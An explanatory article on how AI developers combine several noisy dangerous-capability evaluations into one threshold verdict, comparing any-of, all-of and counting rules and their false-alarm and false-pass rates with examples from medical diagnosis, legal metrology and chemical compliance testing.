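# Combining several noisy evaluations into one threshold determination

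## One verdict from several tests, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The first one dates from September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to publish one that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

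A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices (people with only basic technical training) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model, and it must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft.

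Much therefore depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Developers decide this using dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how well the model does at tasks connected with the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the leading companies' thresholds and found large differences in scope and precision, with little justification for where each threshold was set. The companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check.

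### Why one threshold takes several tests

Developers can't directly test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because that would mean letting a novice try, so they test parts of the job instead. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and has questions for each, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. It also tests whether the model can operate relevant tools, for example to order materials over the internet. A model might do well on the questions and badly with the tools, and OpenAI couldn't tell from either score alone whether a novice could complete the whole process with the model's help. A set of evaluations used to make one determination is called a battery.

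Each test in the battery is a loose proxy for what the companies' thresholds describe. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues think the best public proxy is a simulated corporate network that a model has to attack in 32 steps. But they warn that success there is not a direct estimate of success in real crime. One reason is that every run starts from the same point of entry, which a real attacker would first have to gain by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw.

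### From a score to a result

Each test needs a cut-off, the score at which its result counts as positive. A positive result points to the capability being present, so it is usually bad news, as in medicine. OpenAI sets the cut-offs for its automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds", a name that is easy to confuse with the capability threshold itself.

Speeding fines show the difference. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology (the measurement science behind official checks on scales and fuel pumps), works through an example of a road with a limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should write tickets only from about 107 km/h. The limit is still 100 km/h, but police who use the higher cut-off are choosing to let off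 many drivers who were doing 103 so that they hardly ever fine an innocent one. A developer more worried about missing a dangerous model would move its cut-off the other way, somewhat below the score it expects from a model at the threshold.

AI evaluations are much noisier than radar, partly because many of them are short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Suppose a model can exploit half of all flaws of this kind and the cut-off is 60%. If the flaws are independent, the model will still exploit 12 or more out of 20 about one time in four, by luck. With 200 flaws, the chance of reaching 60% drops to about 0.3%. Language models also answer with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next.

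The cut-off is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly which quiz score corresponds to "meaningful help", and the wording of the thresholds often does not settle it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that many company thresholds leave open whether the model's user is a novice or an expert, and the right cut-off could be very different for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, let alone at what score.

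More questions and repeated runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. OpenAI treats the performance its testers get from a model as a lower bound, since someone may later get more out of it with better prompts or tools. Adding questions doesn't correct this underestimate, nor does it correct the overestimate that results when the test questions were in the model's training data.

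### False alarms and false passes

At the end of all this the developer announces a verdict, and the verdict can be wrong in two ways.

| | Model is past the threshold | Model is short of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: crossed** | Correct | False alarm |
| **Verdict: not crossed** | False pass | Correct |

The same table works for a single test, with "positive" and "negative" in place of the two verdicts. But a test in the battery can be wrong while the verdict is still correct, and how often that happens depends on the rule for combining the tests.

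The most familiar terms for these errors come from medicine, where a false alarm is called a false positive and a false pass is called a false negative. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test flags, or one minus the false-pass rate. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, or one minus the false-alarm rate. *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results* (Mandell, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 women, 300 of whom have a urinary tract infection. A quick dipstick test finds 213 of the 300 infections and misses 87. Of the 700 women without an infection, it clears 595 and wrongly flags 105. Its sensitivity is 71% and its specificity is 85%, so its false-pass rate is 29% and its false-alarm rate is 15%.

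A lower cut-off misses fewer sick people but wrongly flags more healthy ones, and a higher cut-off does the reverse. Mandell therefore recommends high sensitivity for screening and high specificity for confirming a diagnosis.

Metrologists name the two errors after the people they harm. Consumer's risk is the probability that an inspector accepts an item that does not conform to its specification, which harms the buyer. Producer's risk is the probability that the inspector rejects a conforming item, which the manufacturer then cannot sell. A model below the threshold is like a conforming item, so a false pass falls under consumer's risk and a false alarm under producer's risk.

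Error rates in inspection and medicine differ in two ways that matter when comparing them. OIML notes that false acceptance is also called a "false positive", because in inspection the positive outcome is a pass, which is the reverse of medical usage. The denominators can also differ. In OIML's calculations, the (global) consumer's risk is the probability that an item taken at random is bad *and* gets through. For the dipstick that is 87 out of 1,000, or 8.7%, whereas the false-pass rate was 87 out of 300, or 29%. If only 5% of the women had an infection, the same dipstick would still miss 29% of the infections, but the consumer's risk would fall to about 1.5%. A low consumer's risk may therefore mean that the test is good or only that bad items are rare.

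Doctors can measure the error rates of a urine dipstick by comparing its results with urine cultures. No such reference test exists for whether an AI model "could help a novice make a weapon", so the sensitivity and specificity of most AI evaluations are assumed, and any result calculated from them depends on those assumptions.

### What each error costs

After a false pass, the developer releases a model without the strong safeguards it needs. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The mistake can also be hard to reverse. Anterola and colleagues note that if the developer has published the weights, anyone can copy the model and remove its safety layers.

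A false alarm leads to delay and safeguards that bring no benefit. Cases where a developer thought the safeguards necessary show most clearly what this burden is like. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra for several weeks in 2026, and it expected the protections at launch to interfere with legitimate work, including cyberdefense. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

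The metrologists' names fit fairly well here, because a false alarm mostly harms the developer, with some harm to its customers, while a false pass mostly harms the public. The developer also picks the tests, the cut-offs and the combining rule. Anterola and colleagues worry that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, its competitors face pressure to match them.

### "Cannot rule out"

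Verdicts are hardest to reach near the threshold. OIML calculates that when a measured value falls right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. Developers have responded by adding a third verdict between "crossed" and "not crossed".

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from anything they had tested before. Given this evidence, the company "could not rule out" that the model required the stricter standard. It added that determining a model's status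 takes longer as the model nears a threshold, and that it might drop the protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 did not need them.

The framework then in force made this outcome more likely. It required the higher standard for any model that had reached a threshold, and for any model that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe to avoid the higher standard, so weak or conflicting evidence led to more safeguards. A rule that required proof of danger would have let the model through. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses the same formula for Astra, which the company declared over the threshold 25 days later.

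A verdict of "cannot rule out" is different from a request for more tests. OpenAI's framework lets its internal Safety Advisory Group find that a threshold was crossed, find that it was not, or ask for deeper research. Asking for deeper research does not by itself settle how to treat the model in the meantime. Metrology also has rules for unclear cases. Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, added decision rules with "conditional or inconclusive results" to the second edition of its guide on compliance.

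Whether a verdict of "cannot rule out" counts as an error depends on what the developer does with the model. If the developer applies the safeguards, the verdict has the same effect as "crossed", and for a model that was below the threshold, the consequences are those of a false alarm, even though the statement was true. If a developer gave the same verdict and released the model without safeguards, some of those releases would be false passes.

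### The same rule in two wordings

"Pass" is ambiguous in this field. A model that solves every problem on a capability test has passed it as a school exam but failed it as a safety check.

The trouble gets worse with several tests. A developer might use three for a biological threshold: written questions about laboratory work, a task in which the model orders materials online, and a session in which biologists try to get dangerous help from it. Suppose a model tests positive on the ordering task and negative on the other two. One company's policy reads, "A model must pass all three tests before release without extra safeguards." Another's reads, "The threshold is crossed if at least one test is positive." These are the same rule, because passing a test means testing negative, even though the first sounds like an all-of rule and the second like an any-of rule. Both companies must therefore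 apply the safeguards to this model.

We can remove the ambiguity by naming each rule for what it takes to declare the threshold crossed. An any-of rule declares it crossed if at least one test is positive, while an all-of rule does so only if every test is positive.

| Rule | Worded for release without extra safeguards | Worded for the threshold | Verdict when only the ordering task is positive |
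|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | The model must pass all three tests | One positive result is enough | Crossed |
| All-of | The model must pass at least one test | All three results must be positive | Not crossed |

"Must pass all tests" is an any-of rule, because one positive is enough to declare the threshold crossed. Anyone who takes it for an all-of rule will look up the wrong error rates and expect false passes where the rule produces false alarms. Under "pass at least four of five," two positives are enough. In general, a policy that requires *m* passes out of *n* tests is a k-of-n rule, which declares the threshold crossed at *k* or more positives, where *k* = *n* − *m* + 1.

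## Any-of, all-of and counting rules

Suppose a developer has five tests for one capability threshold, and each test wrongly flags 5% of the models below the threshold and misses 20% of the models past it. An any-of rule would wrongly flag 23% of the models below the threshold. An all-of rule would almost never wrongly flag a model, but it would miss 67% of the models past the threshold.

These figures assume that the tests err independently: among models on the same side of the threshold, an error on one test doesn't change the chance of an error on another. Medical researchers often assume the same. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, say this is because the assumption simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how one test's errors depend on another's.

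### Any-of and all-of

For short, call the models below the threshold harmless and the models past it dangerous.

An any-of battery clears a model only if all five tests are negative. Each test is negative for a harmless model with probability 95%, so all five are negative with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The battery falsely flags the other 22.6% of harmless models. A dangerous model is cleared only if all five tests miss it, which happens with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032% (about 1 in 3,000).

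Under the all-of rule, a harmless model causes a false alarm only if all five tests err, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. But the battery catches a dangerous model only if all five tests do, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. It therefore misses a dangerous model 67.2% of the time.

The same reasoning works for any number of independent tests. If test *i* has false-alarm rate *aᵢ* and false-pass rate *bᵢ*, the overall rates are:

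| Rule | False-alarm rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *aₙ*) | *b*₁*b*₂…*bₙ* |
| All-of | *a*₁*a*₂…*aₙ* | 1 − (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)…(1 − *bₙ*) |

The formulas allow for tests of unequal quality, and one bad test can greatly increase a battery's errors. If one of the five tests has a false-alarm rate of 30% instead of 5%, the any-of battery's false-alarm rate rises from 22.6% to 43%. Böttcher and colleagues show that an any-of battery's false-alarm rate is always at least as high as the highest among its tests, and its false-pass rate is at most as high as the lowest. An all-of battery's false-pass rate is at least as high as the highest among its tests, and its false-alarm rate is at most as high as the lowest.

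No rule for combining only two tests avoids this trade-off. Two yes/no results can come out in four ways, so there are 16 possible rules for turning them into a verdict. If both tests are better than guessing, only three of the 16 are worth considering: any-of, all-of, and using one of the tests alone.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers estimating how many people had been infected chose opposite rules in different cities. In Santiago, one positive result out of four tests was enough to count someone as infected, while in Vienna all three tests had to be positive. With the error rates of our example, the Santiago rule would have flagged 18.5% of uninfected people and missed 0.16% of infected ones, and the Vienna rule would have flagged 0.01% and missed 49%. Böttcher and colleagues think that health authorities often use ad hoc rules because they lack the theory to compare them.

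### Counting positives

A developer with three or more tests can also count the positives. To get the error rates of a k-of-n rule, start with one particular pattern of results, such as positives on the first three tests and negatives on the last two. If each test is positive with probability *p*, this pattern has probability *p*³(1 − *p*)². There are ten ways to choose which three of the five tests are positive, so the probability of exactly three positives is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)². The probability of at least *k* positives is the sum of such terms:

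P(at least *k* positives) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tests out of *n*. This is the binomial formula, and it needs all the tests to have the same error rates. (If they don't, one has to add up the probabilities of the individual patterns, of which five tests have 32.)

To calculate the rule's false-alarm rate, we set *p* to the single test's false-alarm rate, here 5%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the probability of exactly three false positives is 0.113%, and four or five add 0.003%, for a total of 0.116%. To calculate the rule's false-pass rate, we set *p* to the single test's sensitivity, here 80%, and find the probability of fewer than three positives. For a dangerous model, the probability is 0.03% for no positives, 0.64% for one and 5.12% for two, so the rule misses 5.8% of dangerous models.

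| Positives required, out of 5 | False-alarm rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26.3% |
| 5 (all-of) | 0.00003% | 67.2% |
| *One test alone* | *5%* | *20%* |

The 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules produce fewer false positives and fewer misses than a single test, which neither any-of nor all-of can do. This is because one false positive isn't enough to trigger the threshold, and two misses aren't enough to clear a dangerous model. The 4-of-5 rule is too strict, since it misses more dangerous models than a single test would.

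Many people would instinctively pick the majority rule, and a study of deterrence gives it some support. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, uses the binomial formula to model a hypothetical alliance of four countries that vote on whether to retaliate against an attack. A false alarm means striking a country that did not attack. Aambø scored the possible voting thresholds by Youden's index, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, and the majority threshold usually scored highest.

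In our example, though, 2-of-5 does better than the majority rule by this measure. Its two error rates add up to 2.9%, against 5.9% for 3-of-5, because each test misses dangerous models more often than it flags harmless ones. Youden's index also treats the two errors as equally bad, so a developer who thinks false passes are worse has even more reason to require fewer positives than a majority.

These results depend on the sensitivity of the individual tests, which is the number we know least about for AI evaluations. Suppose testers elicit so little of the models' capability that each test misses 60% of the dangerous ones instead of 20%. The 3-of-5 rule then misses 68%, more than a single test would, while the any-of rule misses 7.8%.

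### What holds without independence

If the tests share a weakness, their actual combined error rates can be far from these figures. But some limits hold however the errors are related.

Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, takes the any-of and all-of rules from the biostatistician Margaret Pepe, who calls them "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". For two tests, believing the positive raises sensitivity but also raises the false-alarm rate, to at most the sum of the two tests' rates. Believing the negative lowers the false-alarm rate but also lowers sensitivity, to no less than the sum of the two sensitivities minus one. Equivalently, the all-of rule's false-pass rate, or rate of misses, is at most the sum of the two tests' false-pass rates.

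Broemeling works through a hypothetical example with two mediocre scans for lung cancer risk. CT has a false-alarm rate of 29% and a false-pass rate of 32%, and MRI has 38% and 40%. If a positive on either scan counts as a positive result, the false-alarm rate is 58%, below the limit of 67% (the sum of the two scans' rates), and the false-pass rate is 8%. If both scans must be positive, the false-alarm rate is 9% and the false-pass rate is 63%, below the corresponding limit of 72%. Broemeling leaves the choice between the two rules to the user's preference.

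The limits extend easily to more tests. An any-of battery has its highest false-alarm rate when no two tests err on the same harmless model, because each error then adds a false alarm. Five tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore produce a combined rate of at most 25%. The lowest possible combined rate is 5%, the same as for one test, and it occurs when all five tests err on the same models.

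Five tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will produce 250 false positives across 1,000 harmless models. A 3-of-5 counting rule flags a model only if at least three tests are positive, so it can wrongly flag at most 83 of the models, or 8.3%. In general, if each test has false-alarm rate *a* and false-pass rate *b*, the false-alarm rate of a *k*-of-*n* rule is at most *na*/*k*. A harmful model passes only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 tests are negative, so the rule's false-pass rate is at most *nb*/(*n* − *k* + 1).

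| Positives required, out of 5 | Possible false-alarm rate | Possible false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 5% to 25% | 0% to 20% |
| 2 | 0% to 12.5% | 0% to 25% |
| 3 | 0% to 8.3% | 0% to 33% |
| 4 | 0% to 6.3% | 0% to 50% |
| 5 (all-of) | 0% to 5% | 20% to 100% |

These ranges are wide, and the counting rules are no longer guaranteed to outperform a single test. When the tests are independent, 3-of-5 has lower rates of both errors than a single test, but in the worst case both rates are higher. The all-of battery could miss every dangerous model if each of the five tests misses a different fifth of them.

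The any-of battery is the only one here that is guaranteed to catch at least as many dangerous models as a single test. A developer who doesn't trust the independence assumption and worries mostly about false passes therefore has a good argument for using it, though it causes more false alarms.

### Setting the cut-offs for the whole battery

A developer who wants to keep the any-of rule but finds a false-alarm rate of 22.6% too high could raise the cut-off of each test. Statisticians have two standard formulas for calculating how much to raise it.

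The Bonferroni correction divides the target for the overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. This works because the overall rate is at most the sum of the individual tests' rates. With a 5% target and five tests, each test is allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, and the overall rate is at most 5% however the tests' errors are related.

The Šidák correction assumes independent tests and solves the any-of formula for the single-test rate. Setting 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ equal to the target *A* gives *a* = 1 − (1 − *A*)^(1/*n*), which is 1.02% in our example. Bonferroni's 1% is only slightly stricter, giving five independent tests an overall false-alarm rate of 4.9%.

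How this affects false passes depends on how the scores vary. Suppose that on each test the scores of harmless models and dangerous models follow bell curves with the same spread, but dangerous models score higher on average. If a cut-off gives 5% false alarms and 20% false passes, the two averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the developer raises this cut-off until only 1% of harmless models test positive, the test misses 44% of dangerous models.

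Five such tests under an any-of rule miss 1.6% of dangerous models if they err independently. That is about fifty times the earlier 0.03%, but still much lower than the 20% missed by a single test with the same overall false-alarm rate of about 5%. If all five tests miss the same models, the battery misses 44%, and the developer would have done better to run one test with the old cut-off. Each test's miss rate rises as more tests are added. With twenty tests, the Bonferroni correction limits each to a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and each then misses 63% of dangerous models.

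If the tests are independent, the 2-of-5 rule with the original cut-offs has a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 0.67%, both lower than under the corrected any-of rule. Raising the cut-offs is therefore not obviously the best way to reduce false alarms.

Researchers normally use these corrections to avoid reporting false discoveries. In a dangerous-capability battery, they reduce delay for the developer but let a larger number of dangerous models through. Applying them is therefore a decision about how much risk to accept, and a developer that makes this decision should disclose it.

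We can also turn the method round and use it to limit false passes under an all-of rule. If the developer lowers each cut-off until every test misses only 1% of dangerous models, the all-of battery misses at most 5%. With the same bell curves, each test now flags 44% of harmless models, but five independent tests all flag the same harmless model only 1.6% of the time. So an all-of rule isn't always lax, and nobody can tell how strict a battery is from the rule without the cut-offs. (For false alarms, an all-of rule needs no correction, because its rate can't exceed that of any single test. Statisticians call such a procedure an intersection-union test.)

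### How medicine defines a disease without a perfect test

To measure the accuracy of a new test, medical researchers need to know which patients have the disease. For many diseases no single test can establish this with certainty, so they combine several imperfect ones. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) defines a composite reference standard as a fixed rule that turns the results of two or more tests into a final diagnosis. It recommends choosing the rule before the study, so that the data can't influence the choice.

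The choice matters a lot, as their example of 100 patients shows, based on a study of trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection. Laboratory culture and microscopy are both positive for 26 patients, only one is positive for 18, and neither is positive for the other 56. An any-of rule therefore counts 44 patients as infected, and an all-of rule counts 26. For the same patients and test results, a new rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98% against the any-of standard, compared with 96% and 80% against the all-of standard.

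Other studies count positive results. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* evaluates each of four tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea against the other three, and treats a sample as positive if at least two of those three tests are positive. *Non-Invasive Cytology Brush PCR Diagnostic Testing in Mucosal Leishmaniasis* requires two positives out of four tests to diagnose the parasitic infection, but the new brush test is one of the four. This gives the new test an advantage, since its own positives help to decide who counts as infected.

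Researchers often don't agree on a standard even for one disease. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* found 21 studies that reported using a composite reference standard, and no two used the same one.

MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, estimated how counting rules affect error rates in diagnosing tuberculosis outside the lungs. They had four test results for each of several hundred patients in New Delhi. Since nobody knew for certain who had tuberculosis, they used latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers each test's error rates from the pattern of agreement between tests. They then calculated the error rates each counting rule would have produced.

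| Positives required, out of 4 | Lymph nodes: false alarms / false passes | Membranes around the brain: false alarms / false passes | Lining of the lungs: false alarms / false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 16.1% / 0.2% | 11.7% / 5.0% | 26.3% / 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 35.6% | 0.7% / 24.5% |
| 3 | 0% / 18.2% | 0% / 55.6% | 0% / 68.9% |
| 4 (all-of) | 0% / 73.6% | 0% / 82.2% | 0% / 91.0% |

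The error rates change as the formulas predict, but the 2-of-4 rule is excellent for lymph nodes and poor for tuberculous meningitis, where it misses more than a third of cases because the tests are less sensitive. Culture, for example, detects about 90% of infections in lymph nodes but only 60% in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. An AI developer could have the same problem if it applied a counting rule that works for its cyber tests to its biology tests.

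The any-of rule also misses about twice as many meningitis cases as it would if the tests were independent, partly because several tests can miss the same case when the sample contains few bacteria.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues point out that under an any-of rule, one positive result settles the diagnosis even if the second is missing, but if the first is negative, the second is essential. A developer that skips a test and clears the model because the remaining results are negative has applied the rule to fewer tests, which raises the false-pass rate.

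### Adding more tests

It seems natural that a model which has gone through fifteen safety tests is a safer bet than one which has gone through five. Whether this is true depends on the rule. Here are the error rates for different numbers of independent tests, each with the same 5% and 20% as before:

| Number of tests | Any-of: false alarms / false passes | Majority: false alarms / false passes | All-of: false alarms / false passes |
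|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% |
| 3 | 14.3% / 0.8% | 0.7% / 10.4% | 0.01% / 48.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% / 0.03% | 0.12% / 5.8% | 0.00003% / 67.2% |
| 9 | 37.0% / 0.00005% | 0.003% / 2.0% | about 0% / 86.6% |
| 15 | 53.7% / about 0% | 0.00002% / 0.4% | about 0% / 96.5% |

With fifteen tests, the any-of battery flags more than half of all harmless models, and the all-of battery misses nearly all dangerous ones. Only the majority rule reduces both kinds of error. As the number of tests grows, the share of positives settles near 5% for a harmless model and near 80% for a dangerous one, so a rule that requires any fixed share between those two separates harmless from dangerous models increasingly well. The all-of rule requires 100%, which is more than a dangerous model's share. The any-of rule requires one positive however many tests there are, and with twenty tests a harmless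 model gets one on average.

Part of this pattern holds even if the tests aren't independent. Under an any-of rule, a new test can only add models to the flagged group, so false passes can't rise and false alarms can't fall. Under an all-of rule, a new test can only remove models from that group, so the reverse holds.

This is true even if the new test is uninformative. Suppose the developer adds a coin toss to the five tests and counts heads as positive. Under the any-of rule, the false-pass rate halves to 0.016%, while the false-alarm rate rises to 61%. Under the all-of rule, the coin raises the false-pass rate from 67% to 84%. A lower false-pass rate therefore doesn't prove that the battery has become better at distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones.

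Adding useful tests also has diminishing returns. Naaktgeboren and colleagues explain that under an any-of rule each additional test finds fewer new cases, because fewer remain, and eventually adds only false alarms. In our example, a second test cuts false passes by 16 percentage points and adds 4.8 points of false alarms. A fifth test cuts false passes by only 0.13 points and still adds 4.1 points of false alarms. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) derives the general result that adding tests to an any-of standard raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) also warns that more tests can make a composite standard less accurate.

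The fifth test could still be worth adding. If half of all models are dangerous, it is worthwhile when a false pass is more than about 32 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one model in ten is dangerous, a false pass has to be about 290 times as harmful. The ratio could be that high, because a false pass could kill thousands of people, while a false alarm might cause a few weeks of delay. In medicine, Böttcher and Felder (2025) compared single tests with all-of, any-of and majority rules for prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and coronary artery disease in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. In all three cases, the best choice also depended on how likely the patient was to be ill and on the benefits and harms of treatment.

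The wording of a policy can also determine whether adding a test leads to more misses or more false alarms. Suppose a developer's policy requires a model to pass "at least four" tests to avoid extra safeguards. With five tests, this is a 2-of-5 rule, and it misses 0.67% of dangerous models. If the developer adds a sixth, equally accurate test without changing the policy, a model can fail two tests and still avoid the safeguards. The rule is then 3-of-6 and misses 1.7%. If the developer also changes "four" to "five", the battery misses only 0.16%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 2.3% to 3.3%.

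## Several requirements, each with its own limit

The rules in the previous section assume that all the tests measure the same thing. If three of five tests for one capability are positive and two are negative, some of them must be wrong. When tests measure different requirements, a pass and a fail can both be right. An upholstery fabric, for example, has to be strong, keep its colour and resist fire. If it passes the strength test and fails the fire test, it can be both strong and flammable, and it should not go on sale.

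Some capability thresholds are crossed when a model meets any one of several conditions. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, has two such conditions. A developer can choose how to combine several tests of the same condition, such as by counting positives, but not how to combine the conditions, because under the threshold's definition, meeting one is enough.

Confusing the two situations leads to large errors. The five tests from before each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a false-pass rate of 20%. When they all measure one capability and err independently, an any-of rule misses 0.03% of dangerous models. Now suppose each test measures a different capability with its own limit, and a model is past only one of the limits. Only one test can catch this model unless another gives a false alarm, so the any-of rule misses it 16% of the time. A majority rule misses it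 99% of the time, because it flags the model only if at least two of the other four tests give false alarms.

### Particular and total risk

Chemists often have to check several limits at once. In the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2020) explain how to calculate the probability of a wrong verdict on a material with several components. (IUPAC is the international union of chemists, and CITAC is an international body for reliable chemical measurement.) They call this probability the particular risk when the verdict is on one component, and the total risk when it is on the whole material.

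Both risks can be global or specific. The global consumer's risk, discussed earlier with OIML's guide, is the probability that an item taken at random is bad and is accepted. The specific consumer's risk is the probability that an item the laboratory has already measured and accepted is bad, given its measurements.

Suppose a laboratory measures four components of a batch and finds all of them within their limits. Measurements are uncertain, so each component still has a 5% chance of really being outside. If these chances are independent, all four components are really within their limits with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The total specific risk is therefore 18.5%, although each particular risk is only 5%. In general, if component *i* has particular risk *Rᵢ*:

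Total specific consumer's risk = 1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)…(1 − *Rₙ*)

A rejection becomes safer with each additional component that fails, unlike an acceptance, which becomes less safe with each additional component that passes with some doubt. If two components measure outside their limits, and each has a 30% chance of actually being within its limit, the chance that both are is only 9%.

Calculating the global risk also requires the share of batches that pass. Suppose each component measures within its limit in 90% of batches, including the 5% of all batches in which its true value is outside the limit. If the components are independent, all four measure within their limits in 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, of batches. The measured and true values of all four are within the limits in 0.85⁴, or 52.2%, of batches. The difference, 13.4%, is the total global consumer's risk.

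The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* concludes from such examples that the total risk increases with the number of components. This is true of the specific risk, but not always of the global risk. In the example just given, the global risk peaks at 15.8% with eight components and falls to 8.3% with twenty. With twenty components, 68% of the batches that pass are bad, but only 12% of batches pass. The global risk can therefore be low because the inspector rejects almost everything.

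### Denatured alcohol at customs

In one of the guide's case studies, customs officers need to check that a batch of alcohol is denatured. Manufacturers denature alcohol for industrial use by making it undrinkable, which exempts it from the excise duty on drinking alcohol. Under the European Union's common procedure, for every 100 litres of pure ethanol, a batch must contain at least 3 litres of isopropyl alcohol, 3 litres of methyl ethyl ketone and 1 gram of denatonium benzoate, an extremely bitter compound. The customs authority is the "consumer" because it loses money if it accepts a batch that doesn't comply.

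Kuselman and colleagues consider a batch that passes on all three:

| Component, per 100 litres of ethanol | Limit | Measured | Standard uncertainty | Chance of really being below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol | 3 L | 3.10 L | 0.05 L | 1.4% |
| Methyl ethyl ketone | 3 L | 3.10 L | 0.07 L | 4.5% |
| Denatonium benzoate | 1 g | 1.05 g | 0.07 g | 13.8% |
| **Whole batch** | | | | **18.8%** |

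They calculated the chances in the last column by combining each measurement with an assumption about how much batches usually vary. They had no data on this variation, so they based the assumption on what a validation report treated as acceptable. The percentages are only as reliable as that assumption.

Most of the total risk comes from the denatonium benzoate, whose measured value is less than one standard uncertainty above the limit. Without it, the total risk would be 5.9%. A laboratory could therefore make the verdict more reliable by measuring this component more precisely, but would gain almost nothing from a better measurement of the isopropyl alcohol.

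For a population of batches that on average contain 5% more of the two liquids than required and 10% more denatonium benzoate, the total global risk is 6.6%. This is much lower than 18.8%, but about half of these batches fail the check, and about 13% of those that pass are bad.

### When the properties are linked

The formula for the total risk assumes that the components vary independently. If they don't, four particular risks of 5% can produce a total specific risk anywhere between 5% and 20%. The total is 5% if all four components are always outside their limits together, and 20% if no two can be outside at once. Assuming independence gives 18.5%, which is close to the worst case.

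Correlation between components can also change the particular risks, because a measurement of one component then provides evidence about another, and this makes the overall effect hard to predict. Kuselman and colleagues studied 105 lots of a cold and flu tablet with four active ingredients, each of which had to be within 5% of the amount on the label. Three of the ingredients tended to vary together, but the total global risk was still 0.19%, the same as for independent ingredients. A much stronger correlation of 0.7 between all four would have lowered the risk to 0.10%. For a single lot, the stronger correlation could raise or lower the specific risk, depending on what the laboratory had measured.

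Their most dramatic result is for a platinum-rhodium alloy, which has limits on platinum, rhodium, total impurities and a subgroup of three precious-metal impurities. They calculated a global risk of about 1 in 160 if the four measured values were uncorrelated, but only 1 in 1.8 million with the correlations found in 100 batches. They concluded that there was practically no chance of a bad batch leaving the plant.

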